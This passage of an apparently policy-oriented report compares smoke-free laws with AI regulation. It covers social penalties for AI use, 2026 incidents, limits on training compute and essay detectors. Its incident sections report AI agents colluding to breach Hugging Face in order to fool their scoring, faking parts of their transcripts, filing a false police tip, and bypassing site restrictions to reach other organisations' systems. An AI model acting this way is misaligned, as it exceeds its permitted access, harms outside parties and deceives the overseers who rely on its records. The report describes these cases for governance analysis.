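None of these policies works through disapproval alone. A campaign may show a diseased lung, which frightens smokers, or a child breathing a parent's smoke, which shames them. Taxes work mainly through price. Norms probably reduced smoking, but nobody has separated their effect well enough to give a reliable figure. Alamar and Glantz's 15% comes from a correlation and is best read as an upper estimate.

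### What disapproval does to the people who still smoke

In Scotland, 35% of adults in the most deprived areas smoked, compared with 11% in the least deprived, according to *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation* (Lucherini, Rooke and Amos, 2018). The paper cites interviews in which disadvantaged British smokers described themselves as "lepers", while better-off smokers in New Zealand explained their addiction in ways that protected their self-respect. Some public health researchers defend stigma when it gets people to quit, while others think it makes life harder for people who are already disadvantaged.

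Sæbø and Lund (2024), in *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, analyzed two surveys of 7,792 Norwegian adults from 2011 and 2013. In these surveys, 59.1% agreed that most people think less of a person who smokes. Richer and better-educated people agreed more often. This does not show who suffers most from stigma, because a rich nonsmoker can believe that the public looks down on smokers without having experienced that stigma. Smokers who planned to quit agreed most often. Stigma may have been pushing them to quit, or their plans may have made them more aware of it.

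Stigma can also lead smokers to lie. Studies cited in *Resistance to anti-smoking messages related to the higher smoking stigma* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared Korean women's survey answers with cotinine tests and found that more women smoked than said so. People in Korea judge women who smoke more harshly than men who smoke. A woman who hides her smoking from an anonymous survey may well hide it from her doctor, who then can't help her quit or take it into account when treating her. Ha and colleagues also report that stigma makes smokers reluctant to ask health workers for help.

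Messages that shame smokers may fail for the same reason. Ha and colleagues showed 120 young Korean smokers, half of them women, public campaign videos about either the physical harm of smoking or the shame of being a smoker. The women who watched the shaming videos were no more eager to quit afterwards. Each combination of sex and video had only about 30 people, and the study measured the desire to quit rather than actual quitting. The result still suggests that campaigns should criticize smoking rather than smokers.

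There is also evidence against these worries. Schoenaker and colleagues found that norms were associated with steps towards quitting among poorer smokers as well as richer ones. Robert, Grard and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of school smoke-free policies on smoking stigmatization*, surveyed 12,991 adolescents at 55 schools in seven European countries and found that perceived stigma was no higher in schools with strict smoking rules. Overall, 78% of pupils thought most nonsmokers would not hire a smoker to babysit, and 53% thought most people think less of smokers. Pupils who smoked perceived less stigma than those who didn't.

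Pupils' answers seemed to depend much more on how many others at their school smoked than on the school's rules. In schools where fewer than 5% smoked every week, 44% of pupils agreed that most people think smoking is for losers, compared with 22% in schools where more than 20% smoked. But the answers also depended heavily on the wording. In the Finnish city of Tampere, 63% agreed with the statement about losers but only 34% with the one about thinking less of smokers, and in the Dutch city of Amersfoort the pattern was reversed. Comparisons between countries are therefore not very informative, though the lack of a link with school rules is reassuring. Rules about where people may smoke do not seem to need stigma to work, or to create much of it.

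### Judging a colleague who uses AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four online experiments with 4,439 participants that tested whether people think less of colleagues who use AI. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) gives the details.

In the first study, 497 participants were asked to imagine using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard program at work. Those who imagined using the AI tool expected managers and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to say how they had done the work.

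Their worry was justified, as a study of another 1,215 people showed. Participants read short descriptions of employees and rated those who had received help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had received help from a colleague or no help. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

In a hiring experiment, 1,718 people played managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and those who never used it. The managers' pay depended on how well the candidate did. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, but managers who often used AI were more likely to pick daily users.

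The remaining 1,006 participants judged candidates for particular tasks. People who did not use AI thought AI users were lazy and less suited to manual work such as writing notes by hand. For a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, the penalty disappeared, and participants rated AI users as slightly more suitable.

All of these judgments were first impressions of strangers. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for a colleague with a long reputation for hard work. The hiring experiment deserves the most weight because a bad choice cost the managers money. It found a split between two kinds of manager rather than a general dislike of AI users.

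In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review the same piece of code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, even though they could examine the work itself. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no such difference. Engineers may hold stereotypes about who can program, and AI use may give them a reason to act on those stereotypes.

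### Paying to punish AI users

People lose nothing by giving someone a low rating. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up money to punish someone for using AI. One group of participants had counted small pictures in a grid, such as frogs hidden among broccoli, and could earn a £1 bonus for five correct answers. Some of them could press a button to get the correct count from an AI model.

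A separate group of 491 people, chosen to represent the British population, then received 40p each. They could keep the money or spend some of it, with no gain to themselves, to reduce the bonus of someone who had answered everything correctly. Each penny spent removed five pence from the bonus, so removing all of it cost 20p.

| Tasks done with AI, out of five | Average share of bonus destroyed when AI use was visible | Average share destroyed when workers reported their own use |
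|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed almost 10% of the bonus even when the worker had no AI to use, so about 26 percentage points of the 35.8% average were a response to the AI. Half of the participants destroyed 20% or less when the worker had used AI for every task, so a harsh minority must have pulled the average up.

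Participants were slightly harsher towards people who said they had not used AI than towards people they knew had not used it. The difference was less than two percentage points, but statistically significant. Apparently some participants did not believe the denial. A pupil who truthfully says they wrote an essay without AI may meet the same suspicion.

The frog-counting task probably exaggerates how harshly people would treat AI users in an office. The count itself was of no use to anyone, so workers could contribute only effort, and the AI users had skipped it. An employer who wants a correct spreadsheet has less reason to mind how an employee made it.

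### When the evaluator can see

Evidence that people punish AI users or rate them badly does not show that people use AI less as a result. The strongest evidence on whether they do comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the job platform Upwork to sort images into categories. Workers gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. A human resources specialist would assess the workers afterwards, and 30% of them would get an offer of more work at double the pay.

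Almog told one group that the specialist would see only how accurate they were, and another that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Both groups knew that the specialist had to predict who would be most accurate at the same task with help from the same AI.

Workers in the private group switched in 30.5% of cases and those in the visible group in 26.2%, or 14% less often. The visible group spent about two seconds longer on each first answer but got no more of them right. Their final accuracy was 76.4%, against 79.1% in the private group, so they made nearly three more mistakes per 100 images to avoid looking dependent on the AI.

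Almog also tried to calm these fears by telling a third group that the specialist knew about their good record on Upwork, but they avoided the AI just as much. When workers could choose which of their qualities to highlight in public feedback, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled if the feedback also mentioned their AI use.

The fears were justified, at least among the workers themselves. Almog later rehired some of them to rate each other and paid them based only on the accuracy of the colleague they ended up with. On average, they lowered a colleague's rating slightly more for following the AI three extra times than for getting one answer wrong.

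Disapproval can therefore make people use AI less, not just hide their use. In this experiment, it reduced use because the workers could not hide it, and the group with privacy used the AI more. But most people who draft a report with a chatbot can choose whether to mention it.

### The cost of telling the truth

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed their AI use were trusted less. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less if the designers disclosed it, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

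Being exposed by someone else seems to erode trust even more than disclosing AI use does, according to Schilke and Reimann's own account, the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. Whether silence preserves more trust than disclosure therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If, to take invented numbers, a designer lost 20 points of trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed, silence would preserve more trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below two in three. The chance is usually far lower than that for a paragraph of ordinary text.

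*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested different ways of telling readers that a news article had involved AI, and found that only some of them reduced trust. A newspaper can therefore choose wording that avoids this, but an employee who admits to using a chatbot has less control over what colleagues infer.

KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025, and 57% of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. Some may have felt ashamed, but others may have been breaking a company rule or may have seen no more need to mention a chatbot than a spell-checker.

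Among students, shame looks more important. Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students for *Underreporting of AI use*. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*. Since the students are each other's peers, the two figures should roughly match. The researchers showed the result to other undergraduates and asked them to explain it, and most mentioned shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

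The true figure may be lower than 90%, because students notice classmates who talk about chatbots and overlook those who don't use them, and so may overestimate how many use AI. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used a list experiment, which avoids guesses about other people. In a list experiment, half of the participants see a few harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as having cheated with AI. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of the second group must have cheated, although no individual has admitted to it.

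Among Vietnamese undergraduates, this method put cheating with AI at almost three times the rate that students admitted to when asked directly. That is better evidence of concealment than the gap between students and their peers. The surveys that schools rely on to measure teenagers' chatbot use therefore probably underestimate it, and if a school condemned AI more strongly, reported use could fall while actual use stayed the same.

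### Effort, honesty and safety

Campaigners against smoking could point to one clear harm, the smoke that other people had to breathe. The resulting norm against smoking indoors was easy to obey because smokers could step outside without giving up cigarettes. In England, this norm seems to have spread to smokers' own homes.

People disapprove of AI use for different reasons, and so want different things from users. Those who think AI users haven't earned their pay want them to stop using it, those who care about honesty want them to disclose it, and those worried about mistakes want them to check the output. These aims can conflict. If colleagues treat AI use as laziness, users have a reason to hide it, and colleagues then can't tell which documents need an extra check. A lawyer who is ashamed of having used a chatbot is less likely to ask a colleague to look over the citations.

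The most dangerous uses of AI do not attract the most disapproval. In research described in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people judged AI use harshly for social tasks meant to show care for someone, but were much less critical of using it to write code or organise schedules. Yet a mistake in hospital software could injure many patients, whereas a condolence letter from a chatbot may hurt one reader's feelings. Relying on social norms to control AI would at present do more to discourage chatbot condolence letters than to prevent errors in hospital software.

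Many companies also want their staff to use AI, whereas they gained little from staff smoking. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host, Hal Weitzman, suggested that workers at such companies might exaggerate their AI use, and Imas agreed that the bias depends on the setting. The same employee could exaggerate their AI use to a manager and hide it from colleagues. Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment gives some support to this, since managers who often used AI rewarded candidates who did the same.

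### Will the penalty fade?

If people who use AI are more tolerant of it, disapproval should weaken as AI use spreads. Reif and colleagues found that frequent users were less likely to see other users as lazy. Niszczota and Grützner found that regular users increased their punishments less steeply as a worker relied more on AI. Knowing a lot about AI models, or liking technology in general, did not have this effect.

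But the direction of cause is as uncertain here as it is for smoking. Using AI may make people more tolerant of it, or tolerant people may have been the first to use it. In the second case, later users could still disapprove of AI use and hide their own. Schilke and Reimann's results point to this second possibility, since trust fell after disclosure even among people who knew AI well and used it often. They say it is unclear whether this loss of trust will last.

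*Inspired or entitled?*, a paper on how employees react to colleagues who perform better with AI, gives a different reason to expect disapproval of AI use to fade. Once AI use becomes standard practice, it reveals little about the person, so colleagues start to respond to the quality of the work instead. This is plausible, since few people today would think less of an accountant for using a spreadsheet. But even if disapproval of AI use in general weakens, strong norms against particular uses, such as cheating in exams, could remain.

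The penalty for using AI has so far persisted even though AI is no longer a novelty. In July 2025, when chatbots had been popular for more than two years, workers in Almog's experiment still avoided visible AI use, even though following the AI more often would have made them more accurate. None of these experiments repeated the same test over time, so they can't show whether disapproval is growing or shrinking.

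Over the long run, smoking has declined while AI use has grown. By 2024 only 9.9% of American adults smoked cigarettes. As smokers quit, fewer people were left to object to the next restriction. In the European schools that Robert and colleagues studied, pupils perceived the most stigma where the fewest smoked. Each new AI user, by contrast, has a reason to object to a norm against using AI.

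## Incidents and risks that arise outside any regulated setting

Rules for schools, clinics and employers act on people who decide to use AI, as does social disapproval. In several incidents in 2026, AI models broke into computers or misused websites without being asked to. The models were being used in tests or internal work, so no pupil, patient or job applicant was involved.

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

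On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills by asking tens of thousands of AI agents to exploit flaws in practice programs. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, they found one another through a shared store of software, and one of them set up a message board.

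Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. They got into its servers, mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. According to the investigators, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents.

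Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded the quality of its safeguards. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot settle whether OpenAI had been careless.

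Rules for classrooms, clinics, police forces or hiring departments would not have applied to this incident, because OpenAI was testing its own models on its own computers. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a short summary under the same title, that an internal model did most of the work. Even a perfect AI policy for its own staff would not have protected Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned a simulation, but the agents carried out a real attack.

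Lawmakers could write a setting-based rule for AI laboratories, such as a ban on running hacking tests on computers with any route to the internet. The rule would bind the developer, and inspectors would have few sites to visit. But OpenAI had already tried to isolate the agents. A smoke-free law works because smokers and bar owners understand the fine and want to avoid it. A fine might make OpenAI isolate the agents better, but it would not deter the agents themselves.

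Restrictions on where AI may be used also miss problems that arise during training. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, during training. A rule covering those boards would govern how companies train models, so it would be a restriction on development.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form with a false claim to recall "seeing someone matching the description" nearby. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic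 AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later and told the police nine days after that.

Anthropic described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude bypassed a fee or an access restriction to reach data, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

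A law on police use of AI would have applied to the Philadelphia police, who only received the tip. A person who knowingly gives the police false information can be prosecuted, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the form. The rule that fits best would be a use restriction limiting what a company may let its own models do on other people's websites. It would apply to Anthropic as the deployer of its own model. But its drafters would face the same difficulty as Anthropic, because a list of forbidden actions can include only those they think of.

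In another case, the deployer was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

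An outside company that built tests for Anthropic mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to somebody else's systems.

Unlike smoking in a bar, these incidents were not apparent to bystanders. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only after finding more records in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, without finding another case as serious. A city inspector could not carry out these searches, so any law on such incidents depends heavily on what developers look for and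 report.

### No deployer, or a deployer who means harm

OpenAI and Anthropic could at least switch their models off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, because it believed someone had found a way past the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have had little effect on people who already had copies.

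Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Removing a model's safeguards can cost as little as $200, according to *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from CFG, a European think tank. The article also notes that a company can lose control of a model it never meant to publish, as Meta did with LLaMA.

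Rules on where AI may be used still work for open-weight models when somebody is in charge of the setting. A school can punish a pupil for using one in an exam, and a hospital can forbid its doctors to install one. The rules fail when the user is also the only deployer, such as a fraudster running a model at home.

Someone who uses AI to commit fraud is already breaking the law and is unlikely to obey another law about AI. Some would-be offenders fear arrest, so a use restriction with heavy penalties might deter them. Whether that is enough depends on the harm. English inspectors found 98% compliance after the smoking ban, and the remaining 2% hardly mattered in bars because a little smoke does much less damage than a lot. But if a rule on AI stopped 98 of 100 people who wanted to make a dangerous pathogen with AI, the other two could still start an epidemic.

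### Where someone can still step in

Inference is the calculation that produces a model's answer to a request. A government that has missed its chance to control training can still try to control inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to do this, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For example, a cloud company might check who rents its computers or keep records that a regulator can examine.

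Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari's scale measures whether the technology exists, not whether it is secure enough for a regulator to depend on. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

These controls work when the deployer cooperates and the user has limited skill. None is adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Someone who retrains a model can remove its built-in safeguards, but controls outside the model, such as a platform's power to close an account, may remain. The table applies these findings to the places where a model can run.

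| Where the model runs | Who can intervene | How the control fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's public service | The developer | Users disguise their requests or spread them over many accounts |
| Rented cloud computers | The cloud company | The customer lies about which model is running |
| A private computer | Police, usually after the harm | Nobody knows that the model is there |
| A government's own data centre | Other governments | They cannot inspect it |
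| The developer's internal systems | The developer, and a regulator with access | Agents evade the controls |

Monitoring how people use AI is also much more intrusive for ordinary people than inspecting a few training runs. A company may have to scan the private questions of millions of people to catch one who is planning an attack, and Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

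The Hugging Face attack also showed that the records of agents' actions can be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had faked part of the record. All of these were small tests that a reader could easily spot, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. Still, a monitor needs records that the agent cannot alter.

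### Laws on frontier developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that apply to frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models. California's law is Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing the broader SB 1047.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, tell the state about risks from internal use |
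| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model and, above the threshold, test and secure it, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents |

SB 53 covers internal deployment, which setting-based rules miss. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent the company's oversight. The duties also fall on the firm that built the model, so they avoid the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues found when a weak standard applied only to specialists.

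SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law defines critical incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic harm, and the agents hurt nobody. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue either way. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties.

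All three laws let companies train any model they like if they document it and manage the risks. The EU requires testing above its threshold, but testing can itself be dangerous. The agents at Hugging Face escaped from a test of hacking skill, and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests with their usual safeguards switched off. Lawmakers who demand more tests of dangerous abilities should also say how developers must contain those tests.

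Better investigations would also help. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues had some of this access because OpenAI agreed to it, but a law could make it compulsory.

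Developers have also shown some restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training and delayed or limited some releases, but neither is stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). At the White House in September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a self-policing agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". The agreement carries no fines, though a company that breaks it risks embarrassment.

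### A ceiling on training

Some researchers want governments to forbid the most dangerous training runs altogether. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and describes how an international limit might operate:

1. Governments agree on a maximum amount of computation for training a model.
2. They move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips from the factory.
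3. Equipment in the data centres checks that nobody is using the chips for a forbidden training run.
4. Governments restrict research that would let developers get dangerous abilities from less computation.

People could keep using existing models, on the assumption that none is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe or help build a model that could. The plan focuses on training because the chips needed for it are expensive, hard to hide and made by very few factories. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster of chips that could run it.

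Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposed thresholds for regulation, which range ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. They would use computation only to decide which models need an audit. National AI safety institutes would carry out the audits and could halt development if they found the risk unacceptable.

### How long would a threshold last?

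Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model needing 10^26 operations today is too dangerous, and a treaty forbids training above 10^25. Developers could build an equally capable model within the limit once methods had improved tenfold, which would take about 2.1 years at the slower rate and seven months at the faster one.

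A limit of 10^21 would last longer, about three to ten years, because methods would have to improve 100,000-fold. Under one proposal in Scholefield and colleagues' review, governments would meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and two other researchers suggest doing so every couple of months. Treaties seldom change that quickly. Restricting research would slow the improvement, but governments would then be policing what scientists study and publish. Barnett suggests checking this through regular interviews with researchers.

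Letting a model work longer on each problem, as o1 does, can also replace some of its training. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts. The European threshold does not count the computation a model uses after training.

### Inspectors, rivals and lost benefits

A limit on training needs inspectors whom rival governments trust. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite their hostility, as Barnett points out. But missiles are much easier to count than copies of a file. A government that had trained a forbidden model and deleted it could not prove that no copy remained. Governments may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, which hold some of the chips. If developers learn to train large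 models across many small sites, inspectors will have to find those too.

A limit in one country would be weak because people can download foreign models. Barnett therefore wants an agreement between the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. Governments that saw such a treaty coming might stockpile chips first, and Barnett accepts that enforcement could in extreme cases mean military force against another country's AI projects, a risk that smoke-free laws have not carried.

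A limit could also concentrate power. Several proposals allow training above a threshold only in a single international laboratory, and whoever ran that laboratory would control the most capable AI. A strict ban on further training avoids this problem but leaves today's leading companies with the best models. Barnett would also discourage chip sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. This would make the chips easier to track but give the big cloud companies more customers who cannot leave.

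The benefits people would lose are hard to estimate. Hospitals could keep the AI tools they have, but they might wait much longer for better ones, or for drugs a more capable model would have helped discover. A threshold of 10^21 operations is about 1/300 of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so it would cover nearly every modern language model, most of them harmless.

### Can governments wait?

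These drawbacks are a reason to delay a limit until the danger is clearer, but Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to impose one. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder and classes five of them as almost impossible to reverse: more efficient training methods, new kinds of AI that need far less computation, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive and spread without human help. These are hard to reverse because researchers would still know the methods and no one could retrieve every copy of a released model.

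Governments might not foresee that moment either. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and until a developer has trained a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China, all before anybody decides whether to halt development.

The argument is persuasive about released models but weaker about the urgency of the whole programme. If nobody can identify the point of no return, it may be decades away or already past, and the same reasoning would have supported the same measures five years ago. But reporting and chip tracking cost much less than a halt, and governments could abandon them if the danger proved small. Banning chatbots in schools has no comparable deadline, because a city can introduce a ban in any year.

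Limits on use could help keep the option open by curbing dependence on AI. Barnett's list includes growing dependence, which would make voters and companies resist any restraint. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is fast becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. A rule requiring power companies to keep a way of running the grid without AI would restrict only how they use it, and would make a dangerous model easier to withdraw later.

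### Building defences instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work no matter who has such a model. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences, and say it must become central. They think AI is transformative, but that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast models improve. Two of them earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

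The Hugging Face attack gives this position some support. The agents started with working login details left exposed on the internet, then exploited a flaw in how the site handled uploaded data. Better security at Hugging Face would have helped against those agents, an open-weight model on a private computer or a human hacker, whereas a limit on training would not have stopped a human hacker.

Kapoor and two colleagues are nearly as critical of limits on adopting AI as of attempts to slow its development, so they are not clear allies of people who favour regulating uses. They object to treating existing professions and institutions as fixed, and give as an example the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They would presumably have doubts about some of the therapy laws too. The case that limits on use do more good than limits on models therefore has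 to rest on Wang and Barocas's argument from context, which is strong for tenant screening but weak for a model that breaks out of a test.

The protection that resilience can offer depends largely on speed. In hiring or medicine, organisations take years to adopt a new tool, which leaves time to discover its faults. The agents at OpenAI took less than three days to go from their first message to running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and no organisation had to adopt anything first. Companies can fix software flaws in days if they know about them, but a city needs years to improve the ventilation in its buildings against a new pathogen. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, and limiting development is one way to gain that time.

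## Comparing cases: which AI settings resemble a smoke-free workplace?

Limits on where people may use AI will work best where AI behaves like smoke in a shared room. Six conditions helped smoke-free laws:

- The harm falls on people who are present.
- Other people easily notice the act.
- The place has an owner whom officials can hold liable.
- Stepping outside removes most of the harm.
- Going without costs people little.
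- The product changes slowly.

A rule on AI can do some good without meeting all six conditions, but when one isn't met, lawmakers usually have to make up for it with a measure that costs more than a no-smoking sign.

### Who is in the room, and who is in charge of it

A bartender who breathes smoke all evening knows it and has a reason to complain. When the harm falls on someone elsewhere, such as a job applicant rejected by software, that person may never find out. Lawmakers then need to use inspectors or require employers to report how they use the software. The condition is also only partly met when the user is the only person present, as when a lonely man confides in a chatbot, because nobody else is there to object.

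Officials can hold the owner of a place responsible for what happens there, as in England, where managers face bigger fines than smokers do. Where there is no such owner, as with a model on a private laptop, they have to find each user. A police force is easy to find, but a city that fines its own police mostly moves public money around. Disciplining officers, or keeping the results of a forbidden search out of court, would probably deter them more.

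Smoke thins out in the open air, so a cigarette in a car park harms other people much less than one in a bar. Moving smokers elsewhere was therefore mostly tolerable, except when they smoked at home around their children. Few harms from AI shrink when its use moves elsewhere. A face search run in the next town can still put the same innocent person in jail. When moving an activity doesn't reduce its harm, displacement can cancel the benefit of a rule, and lawmakers have to restrict the use of the results as well as the activity itself, as San Francisco's ban on police face recognition does on paper.

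Cigarettes burned much the same way in 2004 as in 1964, so a law against lit tobacco could keep the same wording for decades, until e-cigarettes arrived. AI changes much faster, so both a law's wording and the evidence behind it can go out of date. For example, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested students' use of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A rule that names a decision or a task, such as conducting therapy, should last longer than one that describes the software.

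### Can anyone tell that a person used AI?

Smoking is easy to see and smell, but a teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay has to rely on judgement or on a detector, a program that estimates whether AI produced a text. Detectors sometimes flag human writing as AI-generated (a false positive) and sometimes miss AI-generated writing (a false negative).

Early AI detectors were dangerously inaccurate. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026). The rate fell to 11.6% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary.

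The best commercial detectors are now much better on simple cases. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that one of them, Pangram, could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. None of the other tools they tested could. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tried Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on 200 human texts from before ChatGPT, and neither made a mistake. They also recognised all of the plain AI text. (With only 200 human texts, a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5% would still be compatible with a perfect score.)

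Many other tools remain unreliable. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of Jabarian and Imas's work, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so a school that picked a free detector without testing it might accuse everybody or nobody. After human editors polished the same manuscripts, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%.

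Even a very low error rate adds up over many essays. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays, an honest pupil who hands in 20 a year has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that, in real applications from before ChatGPT, false positives were rare for single essays but more common for applicants, who each submitted several. They also rose when a verdict of "mixed" was counted as AI use. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that accuracy also depends heavily on a text's length. That is a problem for primary schools, where an essay may be a single paragraph.

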